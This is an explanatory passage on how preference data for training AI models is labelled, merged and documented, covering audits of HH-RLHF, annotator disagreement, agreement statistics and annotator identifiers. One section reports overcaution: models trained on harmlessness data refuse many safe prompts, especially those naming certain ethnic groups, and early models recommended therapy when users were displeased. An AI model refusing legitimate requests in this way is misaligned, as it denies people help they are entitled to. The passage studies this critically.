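Forced choice explains both of the large categories. If replies were scored for harm from 0 to 10, a pair scoring 9 and 7 would produce the same kind of record as a pair scoring 2 and 0, with the less harmful reply marked "chosen". The reward model's formula uses only the gap between the scores the model gives the two replies, so the model can't learn from these records that a reply with a harm score of 7 is still bad. Nonsense also wins easily, because misunderstanding a request for burglary tips does less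 harm than providing them. Chehbouni and colleagues say that annotators preferred a failed reply to a toxic one, but the annotators had only marked the toxic reply as worse.

The audited replies appear to be the 42,000 from Anthropic's first stage, when the project had only one model. The 44.5 per cent therefore probably reflects that model's incompetence as well as the design of the task.

Three extra fields would have exposed these problems without an audit:

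- A "both bad" option would have identified many of the pairs in which both replies were harmful. It might not have caught the failures, since a worker thinking only about harm has no reason to object to nonsense.
- Absolute ratings of each reply, for harm and for helpfulness separately, would have caught both problems.
- A severity rating for each request would have separated violent crime from trivial provocations, which now count equally.

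The BeaverTails dataset also shows that absolute labels work. Its annotators checked each answer against 14 categories of harm before ranking the answers. Readers can see from those labels that 45 per cent of the preferred answers were harmful. OpenAI's contractors also scored each InstructGPT response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, before ranking the responses.

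The audit shows why instructions should be released with the data. Chehbouni and colleagues cite the question "If you were eating alphabet soup, what would you write?" as a sign that workers had very different ideas of harm. But Anthropic's list of ideas for harmlessness conversations included nonsense questions and questions that assume abilities the AI lacks, such as eating, so the worker may have been following instructions. In the same list, Anthropic suggested treating factual errors as harmful, so its regular workers got some guidance on harm, though not a definition.

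The main limitation of the audit is that its authors were the only annotators and labelled each reply once. When they labelled 400 replies again, the totals for each category stayed similar, but agreement on individual replies was only moderate (Cohen's kappa was 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They disagreed, for example, about a reply that withheld support from Black Lives Matter and wished the movement were less confrontational. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but only a very different standard would make most of the replies acceptable.

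### Why Anthropic left harm undefined

Bai and colleagues wanted to test whether their training methods worked, "not to define or prescribe" what helpful and harmless mean. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be about as useful as a smaller dataset with stricter checks. That was reasonable for an experiment on methods, but in a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

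The choice is harder to defend once other people treat the labels as a standard of safety. By the time of the audit, more than 1,000 papers had cited the dataset and developers had used it to train over 200 models. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 of the most relevant papers, and half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, or a downside of alignment, often as if it were unavoidable. Bai and colleagues had attributed part of the conflict between the two goals to their own instructions, which had workers always pick the worse reply. As a result, the data contained few examples of a good response to a harmful request, such as one that talks the person out of it. Bai and colleagues advised others to have workers pick the better reply.

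### What models learned from the labels

Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three small, older models using direct preference optimization. They used the helpful part of HH-RLHF alone, the full dataset, and a filtered version that excluded prompts containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They tested the trained models on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts designed to detect models that refuse too often. The table gives the percentage of safe prompts refused, then the percentage of unsafe prompts refused.

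| Model | Helpful part only | Full dataset | Filtered dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1 / 0.1 | 33.7 / 61.2 | 23.2 / 49.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1 / 1.4 | 16.0 / 44.2 | 17.2 / 39.3 |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1 / 1.0 | 26.0 / 62.5 | 21.4 / 59.3 |

The harmlessness data made all three models refuse far more unsafe prompts, but also many safe ones. On a second test, which inserted different identity terms into the same questions, GPT-2 refused 92 per cent of safe prompts about African Americans and 88 per cent of those about Hispanic people, compared with 30 per cent of those using "young" and 20 per cent of those using "older". These differences broadly match the data, where terms such as "young" are more common in the helpful part and terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmless part.

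Results with the filtered dataset only partly support that explanation. Refusals of safe prompts fell for two models and rose slightly for Pythia. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell for all three, so some of the improvement may just come from the models refusing less in general.

The test also counted any reply containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, even if the model was apologising for not understanding. The word "sorry" appeared in 20 per cent of GPT-2's outputs after training on the full dataset and in 0.1 per cent after training on the helpful part. Some of the apparent safety is probably confusion that the models copied from the failed replies. Chehbouni and colleagues didn't train a model with those replies removed, so the amount is unknown. Bai and colleagues had seen a related problem in their early models, which recommended therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure.

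### One vote under different instructions

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI wrote detailed guidelines for InstructGPT, which Lambert calls a popular example of data instructions. In the excerpt included in the paper, OpenAI tells contractors that truthfulness and harmlessness matter more than helpfulness for most tasks. A much more helpful answer can still rank higher if it is only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject isn't high-stakes, like medicine or law.

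These guidelines were for the final evaluations. When contractors labelled the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first. Anyone who used the published excerpt to relabel the training data would reverse the priorities and could wrongly report that the original labels didn't replicate. OpenAI also revised its instructions during the project, so a release should show which version applied to each label.

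Meta told the annotators of Community Alignment to go by their own preferences. Suppose a user asks whether to halve a prescribed dose before a long flight. Response A is clear and specific but contains an error. Response B is vague and suggests calling a pharmacist. An annotator votes for B.

| Instructions | What the annotator should judge | What the vote for B means |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training | Helpfulness to the user first | B seemed more helpful, or the annotator ignored the priorities |
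| InstructGPT, final evaluation | Truth and harmlessness first, especially in medicine | The annotator followed the guidelines |
| Community Alignment | Personal preference | This person likes B better |
| *CommunityBench* | Fit with a written profile of a community, without personal bias | B suits that community better |

All four votes would look the same in a file with only a prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one. A reward model trained on a mixture of them would learn an average of the answers to four different questions. The problem can also arise within a single project. If someone tested InstructGPT's reward model on votes from the final evaluation, some of its apparent errors would come only from the change in instructions.

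OpenAI gave its contractors rules, but like Meta it also relied on their personal opinion in borderline cases. It told them to ask "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" who was trying to help. InstructGPT's labels for those cases therefore also depend on who the contractors were.

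## Individual votes and disagreement

OpenAI and Meta left some judgments to their annotators' own opinions, so annotators with different opinions vote differently. Projects that collect several votes on each pair of responses usually merge them into one label before training, and many publish only that label.

### What a merged label loses

Suppose five annotators compare two explanations of a tax rule, and all five prefer response A. They then compare two condolence messages for a grieving friend and split 3–2 in favour of A. A majority vote gives both pairs the same label, "A preferred".

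The two results imply very different scores. Turning the Bradley–Terry formula round gives the score gap that matches a given split:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of people who prefer A

For the 3–2 pair, p is 0.6 and the gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. For the 5–0 pair, p is 1 and no finite gap fits best, because a larger gap always fits slightly better. Five votes are too few to determine how large the gap should be. Even with a gap of 2, where each annotator has an 88 per cent chance of picking A, all five would pick A only about half the time.

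The table shows the training penalty on the 3–2 pair for two possible gaps, using either all five votes or the merged label.

| Score gap | Predicted chance of A | Average penalty, five votes | Penalty, merged label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.25 | 0.05 |

A small gap between the two responses' reward scores fits the five individual votes much better than a large gap does. The large gap fits the merged label better, so training on that label pushes the model to be confident about a pair that divided the annotators. Similar pairs with the opposite label may limit that confidence, but this row won't.

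Merging votes into one label also makes new labels hard to compare with old ones. If 60 per cent of all potential annotators prefer A, a panel of five will still choose B by majority about 32 per cent of the time. Two separate panels will disagree about 43 per cent of the time, so a team that relabelled many such pairs would see almost half the labels change, even with the same procedure and population. If the original votes were public, the team could see that those pairs had been close and expect the changes.

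### The ceiling on accuracy

A 60–40 split also limits how well a reward model can predict people's choices. The model gives each response one score, so it has to favour the same response for every voter. If it favours A, it will predict a new vote correctly 60 per cent of the time, and more training data cannot raise that figure. Only a model that is also given the voter's identity could do better.

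For a whole dataset, the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy is the majority's average share of the vote. If half the pairs split 90–10 and half split 60–40, the ceiling is 75 per cent. A reward model that reaches 72 per cent on those pairs is nearly as good as possible, while the same score would be poor on pairs that everyone judges alike. HH-RLHF has only one vote per pair, so outsiders can't tell how many of the errors that Anthropic's reward model made on it were due to the model rather than to disagreement among annotators.

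In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had two groups of five professional designers compare posters, logos and other designs from four image generators. A small model trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1 per cent accuracy, against an estimated "single-rater ceiling" of 74.1 per cent. Zhu and colleagues describe the model as approaching the ceiling, which is generous, since it covered a little under half the distance from guessing to the ceiling.

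Small panels make the ceiling look too high. If people are evenly divided, the true ceiling is 50 per cent, but the larger side will have 69 per cent of the votes on average in a panel of five, and 62 per cent in a panel of ten. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) corrects for small panels in datasets where people label the emotions in a text. It estimates that at least about 33 per cent of the error on one dataset, GoEmotions, is irreducible. The range of uncertainty was twice as wide for GoEmotions, which has sparser labels, as for another dataset, BRIGHTER. The paper advises dataset designers to choose the number of annotators based on the precision they need.

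### Agreement coefficients

Projects that don't publish their votes often publish a measure of agreement instead. The simplest is raw agreement, the share of pairs of votes on the same item that match. Five votes form ten pairs, and in the 5–0 example all ten match. In the 3–2 example only four match, three among the annotators who chose A and one between the two who chose B. Raw agreement across both items is 14 out of 20, or 70 per cent.

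Some of those matches would occur by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Observed disagreement here is 6 of 20 pairs, or 0.30. The disagreement expected by chance is calculated by pooling all ten votes, eight for A and two for B. Of the 45 possible pairs, 8 × 2 = 16 differ, or 0.356. Alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.356, or about 0.16, which gives a much worse impression than 70 per cent agreement.

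The letters A and B are arbitrary in a preference dataset. If someone had listed the two messages of comfort in the opposite order, the pool would have seven votes for A and three for B, and alpha would be 0.36 for the same judgments. This problem goes away in a large dataset with shuffled positions, where expected disagreement is near 0.5. Readers of a published alpha therefore need to know whether the project shuffled the positions.

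Even a correctly calculated alpha can't replace the individual votes. The two imaginary datasets below have five votes per pair, and A and B win equally often in both. The last column assumes the observed vote split is the true split.

| Votes | Raw agreement | Alpha | Accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair splits 4–1 | 60% | 0.2 | 80% |
| A third split 5–0, the rest 3–2 | 60% | 0.2 | 73% |

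The agreement figures don't show that the first dataset has a clear favourite in every pair, while votes in the second are almost evenly split on most pairs and unanimous on the rest. A developer who knew this might want to train on the second dataset's unanimous pairs and treat the others with caution.

The designers in *TASTE* also marked images for hallucinations, meaning content that departed from the prompt, as none, minor or major. Alpha was 0.14 in one group and 0.17 in the other, which suggests very little agreement, but the individual marks show a much narrower dispute. The designers split only between none and minor on more than half of the images, and only between minor and major on 5 per cent. Zhu and colleagues propose a tighter definition of a minor hallucination for the next round, an idea they could not have drawn from alpha alone.

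### Why annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained and released the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which had been available only in merged form. They also restored the pairs with high disagreement that HelpSteer2's original public version had left out.

One study counted a pair of responses as diverging if annotators preferred different ones, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39 per cent of MultiPref's pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2's diverged. Part of the difference may be due to method, since MultiPref's annotators compared the responses directly, while HelpSteer2's scored each one separately and the researchers worked out preferences from the scores.

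The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to find the causes of disagreement, and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then categorized 50 more pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
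| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Claims about what the model can do | 4% | 4% |

When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace made a better gift, annotators disagreed about whether a 356-word response or a 53-word one was better. Disputes over safety are common in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, so the causes of disagreement depend on where the prompts came from.

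Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes rather than annotator mistakes. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears in the table, because the researchers inferred the causes from the responses and did not ask the annotators. None of the ten categories covers an annotator who misread the question or clicked the wrong button. If one response is seven times as long as the other, a careless vote for the shorter one looks the same as a vote from someone who prefers brevity.

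### How reward models treat contested pairs

The same team trained reward models on the two datasets, including one on HelpSteer2's merged scores, which run from 1 to 5. The gap between that model's scores for two responses averaged 1.57 points where annotators agreed on the better one, 1.34 where some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, and 0.86 where most saw a tie. A language model trained with those rewards would learn to favor one side of a dispute almost as strongly as it learned to follow a consensus.

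Training on every vote reduced the gaps but didn't solve the problem. When each response gets a single score, a small gap could mean either that everyone finds the responses about equally good or that people have strong but opposite preferences.

Zhang and colleagues therefore built a model that predicts an average score and a spread for each response. They divided the possible differences between two scores into bands: a tie below 0.5, a slight preference up to 1.5 and a strong preference beyond that. They trained the model until its predicted share in each band was close to the share of actual votes. The table gives results for MultiPref. In the last column, guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

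| Reward model | Accuracy | Ability to identify contested pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One score, merged labels | 66.3% | 0.458 |
| One score, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 |
| Average and spread, all votes | 66.4% | 0.615 |

The first and third models have almost the same accuracy, so accuracy alone doesn't show the improvement. A score of 0.615 is still modest. An older version of the method, which ignored ties and the strength of preferences, reached 53.3 per cent accuracy, though it differed in other ways too. Outsiders who want to train or check this type of model need the strength of each vote and the ties as well as the choices.

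Language models that judge responses in place of people have the same weakness. With one widely used judging prompt, the judge picked a winner in 73.1 per cent of the MultiPref pairs on which people agreed and 73.8 per cent of those on which they disagreed. Zhang and colleagues also examined 50 prompts from WildBench, a public test with an automatic judge, that their model had flagged as the most divisive. In 21 of them, the disagreement was about whether to comply or refuse, and the judge favoured the complying response every time. A model that refused such prompts would therefore lose points even though people disagree about whether it should comply.

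### Variation between people and between models

Before collecting the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues at Meta (a different team from the one behind *Diverging Preferences*) surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of the five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for help with a wedding toast, and chose among four responses to each. Two responses expressed opposite values, such as religious tradition and secular reason, one was balanced, and the last was a default answer from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

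People's choices varied widely within every country, but the overall pattern was similar in all five. A person's country is therefore a poor predictor of which response they would choose, and releasing one average per country would hide most of the variation. The researchers suspect that the countries were similar because the prompts were everyday and non-political. Meta's 21 test models gave culturally similar answers in English, and the range of values in those answers included only 41 per cent of the participants.

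The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default answer. These made up 61 per cent of choices in the United States and 35 per cent in India. When the researchers included them, the results shifted towards values such as individual freedom and tolerance, although many people in each country still tended towards the opposing values. Anyone who wants to test a different rule for handling default answers needs the individual choices.

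Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, used ten votes per item to find two problems. They wrote 2,262 dilemmas, each with two courses of action, and asked 25 models for advice. Where people split about evenly, a model asked 20 times gave the same recommendation more than 90 per cent of the time on average. Where people strongly agreed, some leading models still recommended the opposite in 15 to 20 per cent of cases. With only majority labels, going against a 10–0 vote and going against a 6–4 vote would count as the same error. Taubenfeld and colleagues worry about one model nudging millions of users in the same direction, though they don't argue that an assistant should vary its advice to match public opinion.

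### Noise or information

Developers have good reason to merge votes when a question has a correct answer. If each annotator judges a step in a mathematical proof correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five will be right 84 per cent of the time. NVIDIA's filtering of HelpSteer3-Preference follows this logic.

If the question is about taste, majority voting removes the minority's view. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, argue that datasets should preserve such differences because they reflect the variety of human values, and not only because they help to train better models. They accept that projects should reduce errors such as misclicks and misread instructions, and that these are hard to tell from real differences in practice. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise if it comes from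 mistakes or unclear guidelines, and as signal if the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Researchers should decide which case applies to their task before choosing what to do with the votes.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of handling disagreement between raters. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate 1,761 responses to gender-related prompts on five-point scales. About three people rated each response, and their ratings differed in 85 per cent of cases, though even a 4 and a 5 counted as different. They then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings and used another model to score the toxicity of the outputs.

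| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority for each response | −0.158 |
| First person's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement contains useful information about safety. But requiring full agreement would leave only about 260 of the 1,761 responses, so the last result may be largely due to a lack of data. Averaging, which also merges the ratings into one label per response, did about as well as keeping them all. The experiment is therefore better evidence against majority voting than for training on every vote.

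A dataset release doesn't have to settle how disagreement should be handled. Xu and colleagues point to courts, which issue one binding ruling by majority and record the dissenting opinions. A developer can likewise train on a majority label and publish the individual votes. The votes can't be recovered from a merged label, so publishing them lets others calculate a majority or an average themselves.

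### How many votes per item

The practical objection to collecting several votes per pair is that the same budget then covers fewer pairs. A budget of 10,000 votes covers 10,000 pairs with one vote each or 2,000 pairs with five, and fewer pairs means fewer topics and less varied training data. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports this objection. With a fixed budget, studies with one rating per document ranked the systems under test more consistently than studies with two ratings on half as many documents.

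However, that study compared only one rating with two. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) examined seven datasets and found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make a comparison more reproducible at the same total cost. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the conflict by showing that the best number of ratings per item depends on what the researcher measures.

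They simulated two models, one that answered like the human annotators and another with added errors, and checked whether a statistical test could tell which was better. They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 votes, with different numbers of votes per item. The table shows the smallest budget that worked for three of their datasets, with the best number of votes per item in brackets. The first measure compares each model with the majority vote. The second compares the full split of opinion, so a model that predicts 60–40 loses points if people split 90–10.

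| Dataset | Match with the majority | Match with the full split |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (social media comments) | 2,500 votes (1 per item) | 1,000 votes (120 per item) |
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 1,000 votes (1 per item) | 500 votes (80 per item) |
| D3code (offensive language) | 2,500 votes (2 per item) | 1,000 votes (140 per item) |

For a researcher who cares only about the majority answer, labeling more items with fewer votes each is usually the better choice. Exceptions include a dataset of tweets about jobs with 12 possible answers, where 100 votes per item worked best even for this purpose. According to *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten annotators per item, far more than MultiPref or HelpSteer3-Preference has.

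A budget of 500 votes at 80 per item covers only about six conversations, too few to represent the range of things people ask a chatbot. The budget figures also come from simulations, and Pandita and colleagues could not afford to check them by collecting new data. They also assumed that every vote was independent, although in practice one person judges many items. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), kept each person's votes together, which requires annotator codes. The evidence became weaker. On DICES, with 5,000 votes, the p-value for the majority measure rose from 0.019 to 0.045, just under the usual limit of 0.05. On the Toxicity data, the number of votes needed for that measure rose from 500 to 2,500.

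A project doesn't need the same number of votes on every item. Meta collected many votes on only some of the prompts in Community Alignment, which gave the dataset both breadth and some depth. At the $1.30 per comparison that Banerjee and colleagues estimated, nine extra votes on 500 pairs would cost $5,850, about 7 per cent of the price of a dataset the size of OpenAI's. The cost objection also doesn't apply to releasing votes that a project has already paid for, such as those NVIDIA dropped from HelpSteer3-Preference.

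## Annotator identifiers and backgrounds

Individual votes show how a panel split on one pair of responses, but not whether the same people were outvoted every time. To find that out, an outsider needs a pseudonymous identifier for each annotator, a code such as "worker 17" that links all of one person's judgments without naming them. Background data, by contrast, describe the person's age, country, education or politics.

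A project can have annotator identifiers without backgrounds, or the reverse. Anthropic's red-team file has a code for each worker, but Anthropic surveyed the workers anonymously about their age, ethnicity and education. The project's paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), therefore includes a table of backgrounds that nobody, including Anthropic, can connect to the attacks.

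### A few prolific workers

The simplest use of identifiers is to count each worker's contributions. About 50 of the roughly 300 red-team workers produced about 80 per cent of the attacks, and some workers were much better than others at getting harmful replies. Either fact could have distorted Anthropic's comparison of its models, for example if the best attackers had mostly faced the same model. Anthropic repeated the analysis with controls for both, and the main results held. Outsiders can try the same analysis using the worker codes in the public file, but they can't do so for HH-RLHF, where about 20 workers dominated.

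Even the number of people who annotated HH-RLHF is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues list 115 annotators, but that is also the number of red-team workers, out of 324, who answered Anthropic's survey. If they mistook the respondents for the whole workforce, annotators made far fewer comparisons on average than the 1,500 each that their figures imply. If the released file included a code for each annotator, anyone could count them.

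A small group of practised annotators may be more careful than a large group of newcomers, but concentrating the work in a small group becomes a problem when readers mistake the habits of 20 people for the preferences of people in general.

### Testing on people the model never saw

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons they held back at random. The same annotators then appear in both the training and test data, so a model can score well partly by learning the habits of those who labeled the most comparisons.

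Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, measured how much a model's accuracy depends on having trained on work by the same annotators. They used three datasets of language-understanding problems written by crowdworkers, including OpenBookQA, in which one worker wrote 24 per cent of the questions. Accuracy was up to 23 percentage points lower on questions by five people missing from the training data than on a random test set of the same size.

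Those five people might simply have written harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues took the most prolific annotators one at a time and moved a small share of each person's questions into the training data, keeping its total size constant. Accuracy on the person's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in two of the datasets, so the main problem had been the model's lack of exposure to that annotator. Accuracy barely changed in the third dataset, which has about 400,000 examples. They recommend using different annotators for training and testing.

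A model can probably recognize an annotator's writing style more easily than a pattern of choices. For preferences, the best comparison comes from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained a reward model on four and tested it on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6 per cent for the unfamiliar contractors and 72.4 per cent for the familiar ones. (Their appendix swaps the two labels, apparently by mistake.) The loss is small, but OpenAI had hired all five groups for the same project, so the test is weak evidence of how the model would do with other kinds of people.

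Outsiders could run this test on OpenAI's summaries but not on HH-RLHF, where it matters more because the workers also wrote the prompts.

### How many independent votes a dataset contains

Identifiers also affect error bars, as the follow-up by Pandita and colleagues showed, because one person's votes tend to resemble each other. Someone who likes short answers will favour them again and again. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a correction for groups of related test questions, and it works equally well for groups of votes by one person:

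corrected SE = √(SE² + S / N²)

SE is the ordinary standard error and N is the number of votes. S is twice the sum, over every pair of votes by the same person, of the product of the two votes' differences from the overall average.

Suppose two people cast two votes each. One picks model A both times (1, 1) and the other picks model B both times (0, 0). The average is 0.5 and the ordinary standard error is √(0.25 / 4) = 0.25. Each person's pair contributes 2 × 0.25 to S, so S is 1 and the corrected standard error is √(0.0625 + 1/16), or about 0.35. Two independent votes would have given the same standard error, so each person's second vote added no information.

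The Kish design effect is a shortcut for clusters of equal size:

D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here n is the number of votes in each cluster. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is 0 if votes from the same cluster are no more alike than votes from different clusters, and 1 if votes from the same cluster are always identical. Dividing the total number of votes by D gives the number of independent votes that would be equally informative. In the example, n is 2 and ρ is 1, so D is 2 and the four votes are as informative as two independent ones.

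A cluster can also be a group of people who work under the same conditions, such as the staff of one vendor. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider 1,000 workers who each give one judgment, in clusters of 200. If ρ is 0.1, D = 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, and the 1,000 judgments provide as much information as about 48 independent ones. The table shows how this would affect a finding that 55 per cent of the workers prefer a new model.

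| ρ | D | Equivalent independent votes | 95% range for the 55% result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 52 to 58% |
| 0.01 | 3.0 | 334 | 49.7 to 60.3% |
| 0.1 | 20.9 | 48 | 41 to 69% |
| 0.2 | 40.8 | 25 | 35 to 75% |

Even a correlation of 0.01 is enough to make the new model's lead statistically uncertain.

All these values of ρ are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that stressful working conditions can shift annotators' judgments, but they point out that nobody has directly measured ρ among RLHF annotators. For AI judges, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports ρ between 0.50 and 0.93 when the same model rates the same answer repeatedly, so ten ratings were worth fewer than two independent ones. Those figures don't apply to people judging many different items.

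To measure ρ for people, a researcher compares the variation within clusters with the variation between them, and so has to know which cluster each vote came from. Annotator codes are enough to study individual habits, but studying conditions that annotators share also requires a code for the vendor or site.

A vendor code is less useful, though, when a dataset has few vendors. HelpSteer3-Preference had only two, and *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that corrected standard errors come out too small when there are few clusters. Statisticians have adjustments for this, but they still depend on the clusters in the sample, and two vendors can't show how much vendors in general differ.

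The formula also limits one person's votes to the equivalent of 1/ρ independent ones, or ten if ρ is 0.1, however many they cast. With that value of ρ, the 20 busiest workers in HH-RLHF would supply the equivalent of about 200 independent votes on a question such as whether people prefer longer replies. The limit applies only to averages of this kind. The workers' votes still cover many different prompts, which is useful for training a reward model.

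Researchers planning a new study also have to account for correlation between votes from the same person. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, estimates that a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two models takes about 2.63/δ² votes, where δ is the better model's win rate minus 50 per cent. If that model wins 56 per cent of the time, the study needs about 731 votes. Lee treats this as a best case because it assumes independent votes. If each person casts ten votes and the correlation ρ is 0.1, the study needs about 1,390.

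### What PRISM's backgrounds add

These checks require knowing only which votes came from which annotator. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) also links each annotator's identifier to a profile. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States, and ran 33 separate country studies so that a few countries with many crowdworkers wouldn't dominate the rest. Because they recorded participants' backgrounds, they can also report that the participants are still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and that all of them speak English.

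They then tested whether different people bring different topics to a chatbot. After allowing for the type of conversation they had asked each person to have, 11 per cent of the links between identity and topic were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce about 1 per cent. Older people talked more about elections and travel, for instance, and women and non-binary people talked more about gender. But 84 per cent of the clusters of very similar prompts came from a group of people at least as mixed as a random sample would be.

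The ranking of models also depended on who voted. One of Google's models dropped four places when only Americans' votes counted, while a Mistral model rose seven places among participants from Africa. Some of this movement may be chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people were too noisy to separate the top ten models clearly.

In their last experiment, they tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew a sample of people, found the model that the sample rated highest, and looked at how other people had rated it. Smaller samples were more likely to pick a worse model, a result that can be reproduced with only annotator identifiers. Samples drawn from a single group tended to pick models that left people outside the group worse off.

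In the American data, samples of 100 white people gave slightly better results for the population as a whole than representative samples of 100, but worse results for non-white people. Someone without data on annotators' backgrounds would have seen only the improvement. Even the most popular model was the favourite only 45 per cent of the time when shown beside three others chosen at random.

### Whether backgrounds predict judgments

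Average ratings can differ between demographic groups. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), 262 people rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments on a five-point scale. Black annotators' ratings were about 0.3 points higher on average than White annotators', while the difference between women and men was close to zero.

Each person rated about 50 comments, so the design effect matters here too. If the analysis controlled only for the comment, as the caption to its results suggests, a ρ of 0.1 would make the true standard errors about 2.4 times as large as the published ones. The coefficient for Black annotators would then no longer be significant.

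Predicting one person's answer is a different task. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets containing 147,297 judgments from 2,614 people on subjects such as politeness, offensiveness and chatbot safety. They trained a language model to predict each person's answer from the text alone, or from the text plus the annotator's identifier, their demographics (age, gender, race and education), or both.

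| Information added to the text | Annotators seen in training | New annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race, education | Small improvement | Almost none |
| Annotator code | Much larger improvement | Almost none |
| Both | About the same as the code alone | Almost none |

A new annotator's identifier can't help, because the model has never seen it. It is more surprising that backgrounds didn't help with new annotators either. If the model had learned how age or race relates to people's judgments, it should have done better on new people too.

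Orlikowski and colleagues explained the improvement by comparing annotators who had a unique combination of the four attributes with those who had a common one. Most of the improvement came from the unique group. When only one person in the data is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model had learned what she tends to say.

An earlier study, *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), also found that backgrounds added nothing beyond identifiers. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages. But in *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), backgrounds improved predictions, while identifiers made them worse than predictions from the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues can't fully explain the conflict and suggest it may depend on the dataset and the type of model. Their own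 annotators were all in the United States, and they tested only four attributes.

Annotators' attitudes may be more informative than those four. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) reviews a study that linked judgments of toxic language to people's political and linguistic views as well as their race and gender.

In their 2026 study of behavioural dispositions, Taubenfeld and colleagues collected about 23,000 choices from 550 raters on everyday dilemmas. They describe the rates at which people chose the more empathetic, assertive or impulsive option as consistent across nationality, age and gender. American and English raters both chose the empathetic option 42 per cent of the time, and men and women differed by two percentage points. The largest gap between sizeable groups was six points, between raters aged 18 to 34 and those aged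 45 to 54.

This is evidence against large overall differences between the groups, but it doesn't rule out differences on particular dilemmas, which could cancel out in an average. Most raters were from the United States or Britain, so the study can't show much about other countries.

### Arguments over collecting backgrounds

Identifiers seem to provide most of the annotator information needed to train and test a general reward model. Backgrounds are needed for claims about groups, such as that a dataset is representative or that a model suits women as well as it suits men. Without them, nobody can tell which groups are missing. Meta could publish a subset of Community Alignment balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, with 2,215 annotators in five countries, only because it had asked annotators about their backgrounds. Backgrounds probably matter most for content about a particular group.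 *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* cites a study in which LGBTQ annotators, among others, tended to find attacks on their own group more toxic.

Annotators' backgrounds can be worth collecting even if they do little to predict individual preferences. Suppose 60 per cent of one group and 52 per cent of another prefer response A. The best guess for any member of either group is A, so knowing the group never changes a prediction. Yet a developer that trains its model to give response A will disappoint 48 per cent of the second group and only 40 per cent of the first.

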